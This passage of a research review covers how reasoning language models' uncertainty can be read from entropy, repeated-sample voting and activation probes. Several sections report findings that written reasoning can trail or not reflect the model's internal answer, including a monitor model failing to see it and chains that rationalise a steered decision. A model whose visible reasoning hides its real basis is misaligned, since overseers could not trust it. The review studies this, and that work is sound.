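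However, removing connectives from the measurement may not improve it. In the distilled model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token, more than a fair coin flip does. For example, the words that follow "Wait" tend to differ from those that follow "Therefore". Papamichalis and Ruane don't test whether content entropy predicts correct answers better than ordinary entropy does, and they measured no model larger than 3 billion parameters.

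### When falling entropy means progress

Even when entropy measures only a model's uncertainty about the answer, it can fall as the model moves toward a wrong one. Suppose a model is evenly split between A and B, and the next step of reasoning moves it to 90% for A. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats whether A or B is right. If B is right, the probability of the right answer has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1.

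Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) state in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that falling answer entropy means progress if the steps that reduce it also raise the log-probability of the right answer on average. They argue that predicting text doesn't guarantee this, but that training on correct solutions encourages it. To check, they followed chains from 16 models and correlated answer entropy with the surprisal of the right answer, $-\ln p(a^\star)$. A positive correlation means the right answer became more probable as entropy fell.

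| Model | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

The coefficient is related to accuracy. A chain that ends in a wrong answer will usually get a negative value, because entropy falls while the right answer becomes less probable. Instruction-tuned models may score higher partly because they are right more often. For someone using entropy as a warning sign, a decline is much more reassuring when the model usually solves that kind of problem.

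The distilled reasoning model's negative value on MATH is hard to explain. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute weak or negative values on MATH to problems that exceed a model's abilities, but the much smaller distilled model in Mallappa's experiment solved 78.6% of the MATH-500 problems it was given when it had up to 8,192 tokens. A tight limit on reasoning could have produced the negative value, though this is a guess based on the reproduction, where such a limit lowered a distilled model's accuracy.

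## Do repeated samples still reveal doubt after a model has reasoned?

Repeated samples mostly still reveal doubt after a model has reasoned. When a model reaches different answers on different attempts, it shows doubt that may not show in the answer token of any single attempt. But a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain, and reasoning makes a model's mistakes more alike.

### Why wrong answers need to scatter

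Repeated sampling can measure doubt that no longer shows in a single finished chain of reasoning, because each sample contains a new chain. In the image experiments of Welch and colleagues, agreement between samples remained a useful signal of doubt, while confidence at the answer token did not. The same samples can also improve accuracy through self-consistency, a voting method that selects the most common answer. Many systems use the level of agreement as a confidence score.

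To reveal doubt, the samples have to be separate chains. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) warns against reading the answer at successive points in one chain and counting each reading as a vote. These readings share most of their reasoning, so their agreement shows only that the answer hasn't changed within that chain.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) states the premise behind voting, that several routes lead to the one correct answer while errors diverge. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on some question. If its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each gets 10%, so a large vote almost always picks the right answer, with agreement near 0.4. If all the errors are the same wrong answer, the vote almost always picks that one, with agreement near 0.6. Confidence measured by agreement is then higher for the wrong result than for the right one, and drawing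 more samples makes the wrong result more certain to win.

When repeated samples are put to a vote, a wrong answer wins fairly often. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) drew nine samples for each MATH-500 problem. With GPT-4.1 mini, the vote chose a wrong answer 28.4% of the time, and with Qwen2.5-7B it did so 27.2% of the time. On most of those problems, none of the samples had the right answer. On 6.6% of all problems, at least one sample had the right answer but it lost the vote.

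### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used Qwen3, which can answer with its reasoning mode on or off, to avoid comparing separately trained models. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem from the 8B and 32B versions in each mode. The problems came from MATH-500, two mathematics competitions (AIME and AMC), GPQA Diamond (four options per question) and MMLU-Pro (up to ten).

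The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$,

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If two of eight samples are right and the six wrong answers are 68, 68, 68, 78, 78 and 71, then $C=(3\times2+2\times1+1\times0)/(6\times5)=8/30$, or 0.27. Accuracy is the same in every row below, but the vote is right only in the first row.

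| Six wrong answers | Collision index | Winner of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 0 | Right answer, 2 votes |
| Groups of three, two and one | 0.27 | Wrong answer, 3 votes |
| All the same | 1 | Wrong answer, 6 votes |

The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
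|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

If the ten comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce ten rises about once in a thousand tries. They aren't fully independent, because they involve only two models and the same five sets of problems. Six of the ten differences are clearly above zero when considered individually.

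Problem selection could also have produced the rise. The index can be computed only for problems with at least two wrong samples. A reasoning model makes fewer errors, so those that remain may come from problems with an especially tempting wrong answer. On MATH-500, 25 problems qualified for the 8B model with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that qualified in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.124.

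Faulty answer keys might explain a little of what remains. When the listed answer is wrong, a better reasoner will give the correct answer more consistently, and the index will count those matching answers as colliding errors. Althoubi also reports that the 8B model gave 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without. This is weaker evidence, because a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers that could differ from each other.

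Ghosal and colleagues found that answers varied more as reasoning got longer. However, they forced their models to keep reasoning past the point where the models would have stopped, while Althoubi's models stopped on their own.

### Why voting lost so little

Voting should help less if a model's samples give the same wrong answer more often, but it fixed a similar or larger share of errors in reasoning models than in others. The comparison covered four reasoning models (the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and two Olmo 3 models) and four others (the same Qwen3 models with reasoning off and two Gemma 3 models). On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight fixed about 25% of errors in both groups. Average accuracy rose by only 1.1 points in the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 in the others, but the reasoning models had only about a third as many errors to fix. On the other four benchmarks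 together, voting fixed 16% of errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

The collisions matter only on problems the model mostly gets wrong, because when more than half the samples are right, the right answer is the most common one however the others are distributed. Althoubi uses the term "danger zone" for problems where fewer than half the samples are right. Reasoning shrank this zone from 36.9% of problems to 13.6%, averaged over the ten comparisons.

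Inside the danger zone, voting seemed to work less well with reasoning. When at least one sample was right, voting produced the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance (p = 0.10). Reasoning probably leaves far fewer errors but makes the remaining ones harder to outvote.

### Two entropies after reasoning

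Sampled-answer entropy performed much better than answer-token entropy in Althoubi's experiment. Averaged over the five benchmarks, answer-token entropy had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.62 across the eight models, so in some it was worse than guessing. It also varied between benchmarks, scoring 0.39 on MATH-500 and 0.80 on AIME for the larger Olmo 3 model. Entropy over the eight sampled answers scored between 0.83 and 0.88 in every model.

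Repeated samples still reveal doubt after a model has reasoned, but the signal is somewhat weaker. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of sample agreement from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model. These scores compare answers to different questions, so they partly reflect how well agreement identifies hard questions.

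Lucky guesses put a ceiling on such scores in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. With accuracy $a$ and a chance $c$ of guessing right, it knows a share $K=(a-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers. No signal can tell its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones, so AUROC can't exceed

$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac12\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of its GPQA Diamond answers right, where guessing gives 25%. By this formula, it answered 18% of the questions without guessing, which puts the ceiling on its agreement score at 0.735. Its actual score of 0.605 is still poor, but less poor than a comparison with a perfect 1 would suggest.

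Althoubi fitted a classifier on MATH-500 to predict correctness from six signals, including agreement, length and the log-probability of the answer tokens. For the 8B model, the weight on log-probability changed from +0.129 with reasoning off to −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, if two answers matched on the other five signals, the classifier therefore rated the more probable one as more likely to be wrong. Althoubi's explanation is that the probability measures how firmly the chain has committed to its answer, even when that answer is wrong.

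The paper goes further, claiming that log-probability predicts error in this model. A negative weight in a combined score doesn't establish that, because log-probability may overlap with agreement and still predict correctness on its own. The paper also reports no error margins for the weights, and for the 32B model the weight was negative in both modes.

### Can confidence improve the vote?

A natural fix is to give confident samples more weight in the vote. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the possible benefit with a model that is right 60% of the time. An unweighted vote would need 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than ten would be enough if right answers carried twice the weight of wrong ones.

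Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 combinations. None beat plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. That leaves about 1,000 changed answers, or fewer than four per combination, which is too few for most of the tests to detect an effect. When the votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting may therefore help slightly, but not enough to justify building a system around it.

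Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, shows why token probability is a poor way to weight votes. The study drew 64 step-by-step answers from Qwen2.5-7B for each GPQA Diamond question and measured how far the chosen letter's log-probability exceeded that of the next-best option. Even samples that disagreed with the most common answer had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones had margins above 10 nats. Among samples for the same question, that difference disappeared (−1.4 points, 95% interval −5.0 to +2.2). A vote compares only samples for the same question, so a signal that mainly separates easy questions from hard ones can't improve it.

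Discarding samples sometimes works better than weighting them. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DeepConf, started from 512 chains per problem. On a 2025 mathematics competition, weighting by average confidence raised an 8B DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69.6% to 69.9%, while keeping only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings raised it to 83.9%. The same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. The competition has 30 problems, so the filter gained the first model about four problems and lost the second about one. Mallappa found no filter that helped consistently with 16 chains from a much smaller model.

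A more promising method checks whether each chain leads to the same answer again, instead of using its probabilities. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each chain at three-quarters of its length and had the model regenerate the rest. The model repeated right answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four benchmarks. On olympiad-level science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated right answers 66.0% of the time and wrong answers 22.3% of the time.

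Giving more weight to answers that come back can rescue a right answer that is in the minority. If a question has only two possible answers, and right and wrong answers come back at rates $r_C$ and $r_W$, a large weighted vote succeeds when the model's accuracy on that question exceeds

$$\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}$$

At the rates above, the weighted vote's threshold is 25%, while a plain vote needs more than 50%. In practice, the weighted vote matched the best accuracy of plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. Within a single question, the signal's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, so it is far from a reliable check on any one answer, but it contains information about correctness that the answer token no longer carries.

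### High agreement on hard questions

Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. Agreement among a question's samples correlated positively with whether the answer chosen by vote was right in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

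The full GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers on GPQA Diamond, but its high-agreement answers were among the least reliable. Agreement among its samples reached 0.8 or more in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less on the same questions, but its voted answers were right slightly more often (52% against 48%). The participants didn't record exact model versions, but Ding reran 48 questions with fixed versions and again found that the larger model had higher agreement but not higher accuracy.

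Ding's data also include a paired test of chain-of-thought prompting, in which each participant put the same questions to GPT-4.1 mini with and without the prompt. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose by 6.7 points. The correlation between agreement and a right vote rose from 0.26 to 0.38, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.03 to +0.27. On AIME, the correlation went from 0.55 to 0.58. Ding concludes that the prompt improves the signal marginally at most. That is fair for AIME, but the GPQA interval is consistent with both a useful gain and none. The share of high-agreement GPQA answers that were wrong did fall, from 39% to 28%.

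In multiple-choice tests, some of the agreement between samples is on an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's vote accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its votes chose the same content as before on only 35% of questions. The sample is small, and the error margins on the two accuracies overlap.

On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna found that the most common of 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single random sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Weak models have many questions where a wrong answer is the most common, but the gains on the other questions outweighed those losses. For example, if the right answer gets 30% of the samples and a wrong one gets 50%, a large vote is almost never right,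 so voting loses up to 30 points. If the right answer leads with 45%, voting gains up to 55 points.

Agreement among samples did little to identify wrong votes. When at least 75% of samples agreed, Qwen's vote was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%, barely better than guessing.

Bahuguna doesn't explain why agreement fails. Althoubi suggests that reasoning concentrates errors, but that can't fully explain the failure, because neither of Bahuguna's models is a reasoning model. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated which wrong answers a model favours on each question, then simulated independent samples with those preferences. In five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, using Ding's data, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. The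 rest may come from differences between the participants' prompts. A stable preference for a particular wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most false agreement, and extra samples only measure that preference more precisely. The source of the preference is still unknown.

### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case. They call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. They then tested how well several signals separate each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions:

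| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, since errors selected for perfect agreement will have almost no entropy. It is more informative that the other signals also perform worse, because selecting for agreement doesn't guarantee that. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also tends to assign it a high probability and rate it as true.

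A second model helps because its errors are partly different. Only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for Llama-3.1-70B. Ding reports a higher overlap, but only among GPQA questions that both models got wrong. On those questions, GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option 50–71% of the time, with only three wrong options available. Agreement between two models is therefore better evidence than agreement within one, especially when answers are open-ended, but it isn't proof. Adding a second model to a vote also isn't always worthwhile. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that letting another model overrule the majority could improve a weak model, but had no established advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

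### When to rely on agreement

The same level of agreement can come with very different error rates on different questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers all agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On the much harder MedXpertQA, all eight agreed on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong. A threshold such as "accept if 80% agree" is therefore usable only after someone has checked its error rate on labelled questions of the same kind and difficulty. It is most dangerous on specialist questions that the model usually gets wrong, where users are also least able to spot the mistake.

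Low agreement among samples can serve as a sign that an answer needs more work. Agreement can also be used to save computation without treating it as the probability that an answer is correct. In Ding's data, stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus cut the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 with no change in the error rate. For Qwen, Bahuguna's version of the rule used 63% as many samples as always voting over 64, with almost the same accuracy.

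When all of a model's samples give the same answer, testing that answer requires information from outside the samples. *Unanimously Wrong* asked the questions again with retrieved documents that argued against the consensus. On three medical benchmarks, this overturned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. Irrelevant documents overturned 1.0% of the wrong answers. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without any documents, overturned none of 746 answers.

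## How does the internal belief change while the reasoning is written?

On easy questions, a probe can often predict a large reasoning model's final answer from its activations almost as soon as the reasoning starts, and the rest of the chain rarely changes it. On harder questions the answer forms later, sometimes within a single sentence. By the end of the chain, the output probabilities usually agree with the model's internal belief about the answer, but they can still disagree with its internal belief about whether that answer is correct. For example, a probe may flag an error in an answer with an output probability close to 1.

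### Three ways to read an unfinished chain

Suppose a model has written five paragraphs of reasoning about a multiple-choice question and will write fifteen more. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used three methods to find out which option a model is heading for at such a point:

- *Probe.* A classifier reads the activations from the five paragraphs and predicts the final answer. Its training labels are the answers the model went on to give, right or wrong.
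- *Forced answer.* The researchers cut the chain, insert the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, and read the probabilities of the four letters. This is an output signal, and the spread of those probabilities is the answer-token entropy at that point.
- *Monitor.* A second language model reads the question and the five paragraphs and infers which option the first model favors. It can also reply that the text doesn't show a preference yet.

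If the probe and the forced answer both match the final answer but the monitor doesn't identify it, the model could already give an answer that its text doesn't reveal. Part of such a gap may arise because the monitor's prompt told it to reply "N/A" when in doubt. If the probe succeeds where the forced answer fails, the activations predict the final answer before the model can produce it on demand. The forced answer may also fail because the sudden cut disrupts the model's output. If only the forced answer succeeds, the probe has missed information that the model can use to answer.

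### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues studied two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond.

An ordinary linear probe on one token barely worked. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains it named the final answer 31.9% of the time, when chance was about 28%. They therefore used an attention probe, which reads every token so far and learns which ones to weight:

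$$z=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t W_v h_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{w_q^{\top}h_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}e^{w_q^{\top}h_s}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $w_q$ sets the weights $\alpha_t$, and $W_v$ turns each activation into a score for each option. Each layer had its own probe, trained on chains cut at random points so that it would work at any length. The best layer's probe was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in held-out MMLU chains. Probes trained on MMLU scored at best 67.8% on GPQA-Diamond without retraining.

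As a control, they trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored at chance. That control is weaker than it seems, because any probe trained on random labels would score at chance on new questions. The forced answers are better evidence, because they need no trained classifier and showed the same pattern.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared the slopes of each method's accuracy along the chain. A difference in slope near zero means the answer becomes apparent in the text about as fast as the internal signal grows.

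| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS-120B, hard questions score about half as high as easy ones, still well above zero. The measure also leaves out any constant lead the probe has over the text, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the two are level.

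Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU chains performative because the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer it could already give, but the term is too strong. Forcing an answer at the start of the chain is almost the same as asking for one directly, so high accuracy at that point shows only that reasoning rarely changes the model's answers to MMLU questions. This fits the small accuracy gains on MMLU that Sprague and colleagues and Kurtulush found. A chain that usually confirms the first answer can still be useful if it sometimes corrects it.

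Smaller models settle on an answer later in the chain of thought. In distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% at 32 billion. For the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and climbed mostly in the second half of the chain. Smaller models can probably answer fewer of the questions without reasoning. But most of the probes for the 14B model failed at every position, so some of the difference between models may come from the probes.

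### What happens at backtracking points

Gemini also labeled turning points, the steps where a model backtracked, reconsidered something or expressed a sudden realization. Boppana and colleagues called a chain highly confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. Of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU chains, 215 were highly confident, and these had 2.0 turning points per hundred steps, compared with 4.5 in the other chains. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 5.3 in highly confident chains and 9.6 in the others.

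So models change course about twice as often when the probe shows doubt. These rates don't support the abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. The confident chains also probably come from easier questions, where there is less to reconsider.

It is much less clear whether a turning point coincides with a change of belief. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of 20 points in the probability of the probe's top answer, then checked the next ten steps for turning points. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a jump as in stretches without one on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, they report in the main text that turning points tend to come before jumps. In an appendix, however, they report that 59% of jumps on MMLU were followed by a reconsideration, compared with 35% of stretches without a jump, and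 that the pattern was the opposite on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed with the size of the window and the jump. A "Wait" in the text is therefore weak evidence that the model's belief about the answer has just changed.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains show the extremes. When the model was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option over 90% from the start, and this didn't change as the model went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe rose to 90% for an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38 the model mentioned the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe switched to another answer.

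### Stopping early

If the answer is already fixed, the remaining reasoning wastes tokens. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached a set threshold and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, a 95% threshold saved 80% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the saving is 30% according to the abstract but 40% in the detailed results, which use an 80% threshold and also keep 97% of the accuracy.

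Stopping early can keep 97% of the accuracy and still produce many more errors. If full chains get 90% of questions right, stopping early gets 87.3% right, so errors rise from 10 to 12.7 per hundred. The added errors come from questions like the Python one, where a threshold of 90% could have stopped the reasoning at the wrong answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the moment of commitment more precisely. They forced an answer after every sentence from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. If $p_i$ is the highest token probability at the start of the forced answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

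$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

Suppose the probability is 0.20 before any reasoning and 0.25, 0.22, 0.90 and 0.93 after each of four sentences. The changes are 0.05, −0.03, 0.68 and 0.03, so the boundary is the third sentence. Every chain has a largest rise, so finding a boundary doesn't show that commitment is sudden. The evidence for that is that in gpt-oss-20b's chains for MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence was mostly near its starting or final level.

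Bahuguna inferred from saturated answer tokens that a model commits to an answer before writing it, but did not observe the commitment. Forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning shows when it commits. Gemma 4 typically committed after 13–23% of its tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. After that point, the models often hedged and rechecked their work, but this had almost no effect on the forced answer.

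Scalena and colleagues then altered random numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on mathematics competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it stayed the same in 95%. When they changed 50% of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text matters less, but it still affects the answer, which changed in 28% of runs when half of the later numbers were altered. The comparison is uneven because the second version still contains an intact derivation of the answer.

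Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family affects the timing more than question difficulty does, which seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*, by Boppana and colleagues. The way Scalena and colleagues selected chains may explain the difference. They dropped every question the model answered correctly without reasoning, and *Reasoning Theater* found the earliest answers on those questions. They also kept only chains that raised the probability of the right answer by at least 0.5, so their results provide little evidence about how a model commits to a wrong one.

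### Answers that come before the reasoning

A probe that seems to find a model's answer early may only be detecting the option the model is about to mention, as happened in Han and colleagues' puzzles. That explanation doesn't fit their counterexample, in which Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions. Before the model had mentioned any option letter, the probe for its final answer was already 40 points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the right answer 11.5% of the time. The probe was therefore detecting which answer the model believed, which doesn't indicate whether that answer is wrong.

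Han and colleagues did not always find the answer early in the chain. With a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, a probe a quarter of the way through the chain scored 29.4%, barely above the 26.7% from always guessing the most common letter. The probe used only 64 tokens at a time, which may be why it did worse than the attention probes in *Reasoning Theater*.

Decisions about what to do can also form early or late. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they shifted the activations towards the other decision, the model switched in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning then often justified the new choice. *Why2Speak* (2026) found late decisions in a model that can act or abstain. Three-quarters of the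 way through the chain, a probe still did only about as well as a classifier given only text (AUROC 0.64–0.68 against 0.63). The probe's AUROC reached 0.976 at the end, though by then the activations may contain information copied from the finished explanation.

Settling on an answer early doesn't always distort a model's written reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes chains of thought whose steps are often sound, followed by a final answer that is not based on them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests whether an answer depends on the chain by replacing the chain with dots or a misleading chain and checking whether the answer changes.

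In other cases the early answer does seem to shape the chain. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) estimates a model's initial belief from the probabilities it gives to each option when it answers directly. It measures the strength of that belief by dividing the entropy of those probabilities by the maximum possible entropy, so a lower value means a stronger belief. With five options, an even split gives 1, while putting 0.9 on one option and 0.025 on each of the others gives 0.29.

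When Mistral-7B initially had a strong belief about the answer to a commonsense question, it wrote shorter reasoning that focused more on supporting its final answer and less on ruling out the others. It also tended to keep its original answer, whether or not that answer was correct. These correlations were calculated from averages over groups of similar questions, so they overstate how well the initial belief predicts any single chain of reasoning.

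In a more informative test, Wan and colleagues gave a model reasoning written by another model. They chose questions on which this reasoning supported a different answer from the one the recipient would have given directly. The table shows how often the recipient followed the reasoning.

| Questions | Reasoning by | Answer by | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
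| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

A strong initial belief makes a model harder to persuade. But the table doesn't separate good reasoning from bad, and a model that rejects a mistaken argument because it already knows the answer isn't showing a bias.

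Wan and colleagues also suggest that initial beliefs explain why reasoning helps so little outside mathematics. Mistral-7B's results fit this explanation, since reasoning lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 2.1 points and raised it by 12.6 points on mathematical word problems. But reasoning raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy by 14.3 points on CommonsenseQA, which they rank as the most vulnerable to the bias. They attribute this gain to OLMo2's weaker initial beliefs. That is plausible, but it implies that the strength of a model's beliefs matters more than the type of task.

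### Beliefs about whether each step is right

All the beliefs discussed so far are about which answer the model will give. Other probes are meant to detect, while the model is still writing, whether its reasoning is correct.

Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built pairs of examples that shared a question and earlier steps but differed in whether the next step was true or false. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The probes on the best heads distinguished true steps from false ones with up to 85% accuracy. Because these heads were the best of many on one set of validation questions, their accuracy will look somewhat higher than it is. The most useful heads were mostly in the middle layers.

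Chen and colleagues then combined the best heads into a confidence score and used it to choose among candidate steps. Each candidate's score was the average of this confidence and its length-normalized token probability. On five benchmarks, LLaMA2-13B averaged 58.7% with this method, against 57.2% for both ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and voting. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 reached 77.6%, against 75.3% for chain-of-thought prompting and 76.7% for voting. The gains are small, but choosing among the candidates at random did clearly worse, so the score contains useful information. They tested its calibration only on final answers given without reasoning, where its ECE was 0.018–0.037 for LLaMA2-13B. This doesn't show that it is calibrated for steps.

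*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports a stronger signal for whole chains. A probe predicted whether a chain was correct with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among samples and 0.67 for stated confidence. A probe already reached 0.79 at the first step. Among the wrong chains, 65% had both high confidence and a high error score from the probe. Replacing the activations of wrong chains with those of correct ones made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero.

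The first-step result may reflect the question more than the reasoning, because Wang's probes could predict some errors before the model had written anything. The rise from 0.79 to 0.95 suggests that the activations gain information about errors as the chain grows, but only a comparison of right and wrong chains for the same question could rule out question difficulty as the explanation.

The information a probe can read from a model's activations also differs from what the model can use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied single activations from a chain into the same model's attempt to answer directly. On average, 17% of these activations recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Most single activations in a chain therefore don't hold the answer in a form that the direct attempt can use.

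### Does output entropy come to match internal belief?

In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) measured entropy and applied a correctness probe under three prompts, which asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or about 100 words of loosely related musing. The musing prompt controls for text length. Vera tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice mathematics), with 200 questions for each combination.

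Vera read both signals just before the model's first output token, so they show how the prompt changes the model's initial belief, not how that belief changes as the model writes its reasoning. Each arrow in the table goes from the value under the direct prompt to the value under the reasoning prompt, and the AUROC is for the reasoning prompt.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Entropy (bits) | Probe AUROC (95% interval) |
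|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 11.0 → 50.0 | 2.39 → 0.37 | 0.56 (0.49–0.64) |
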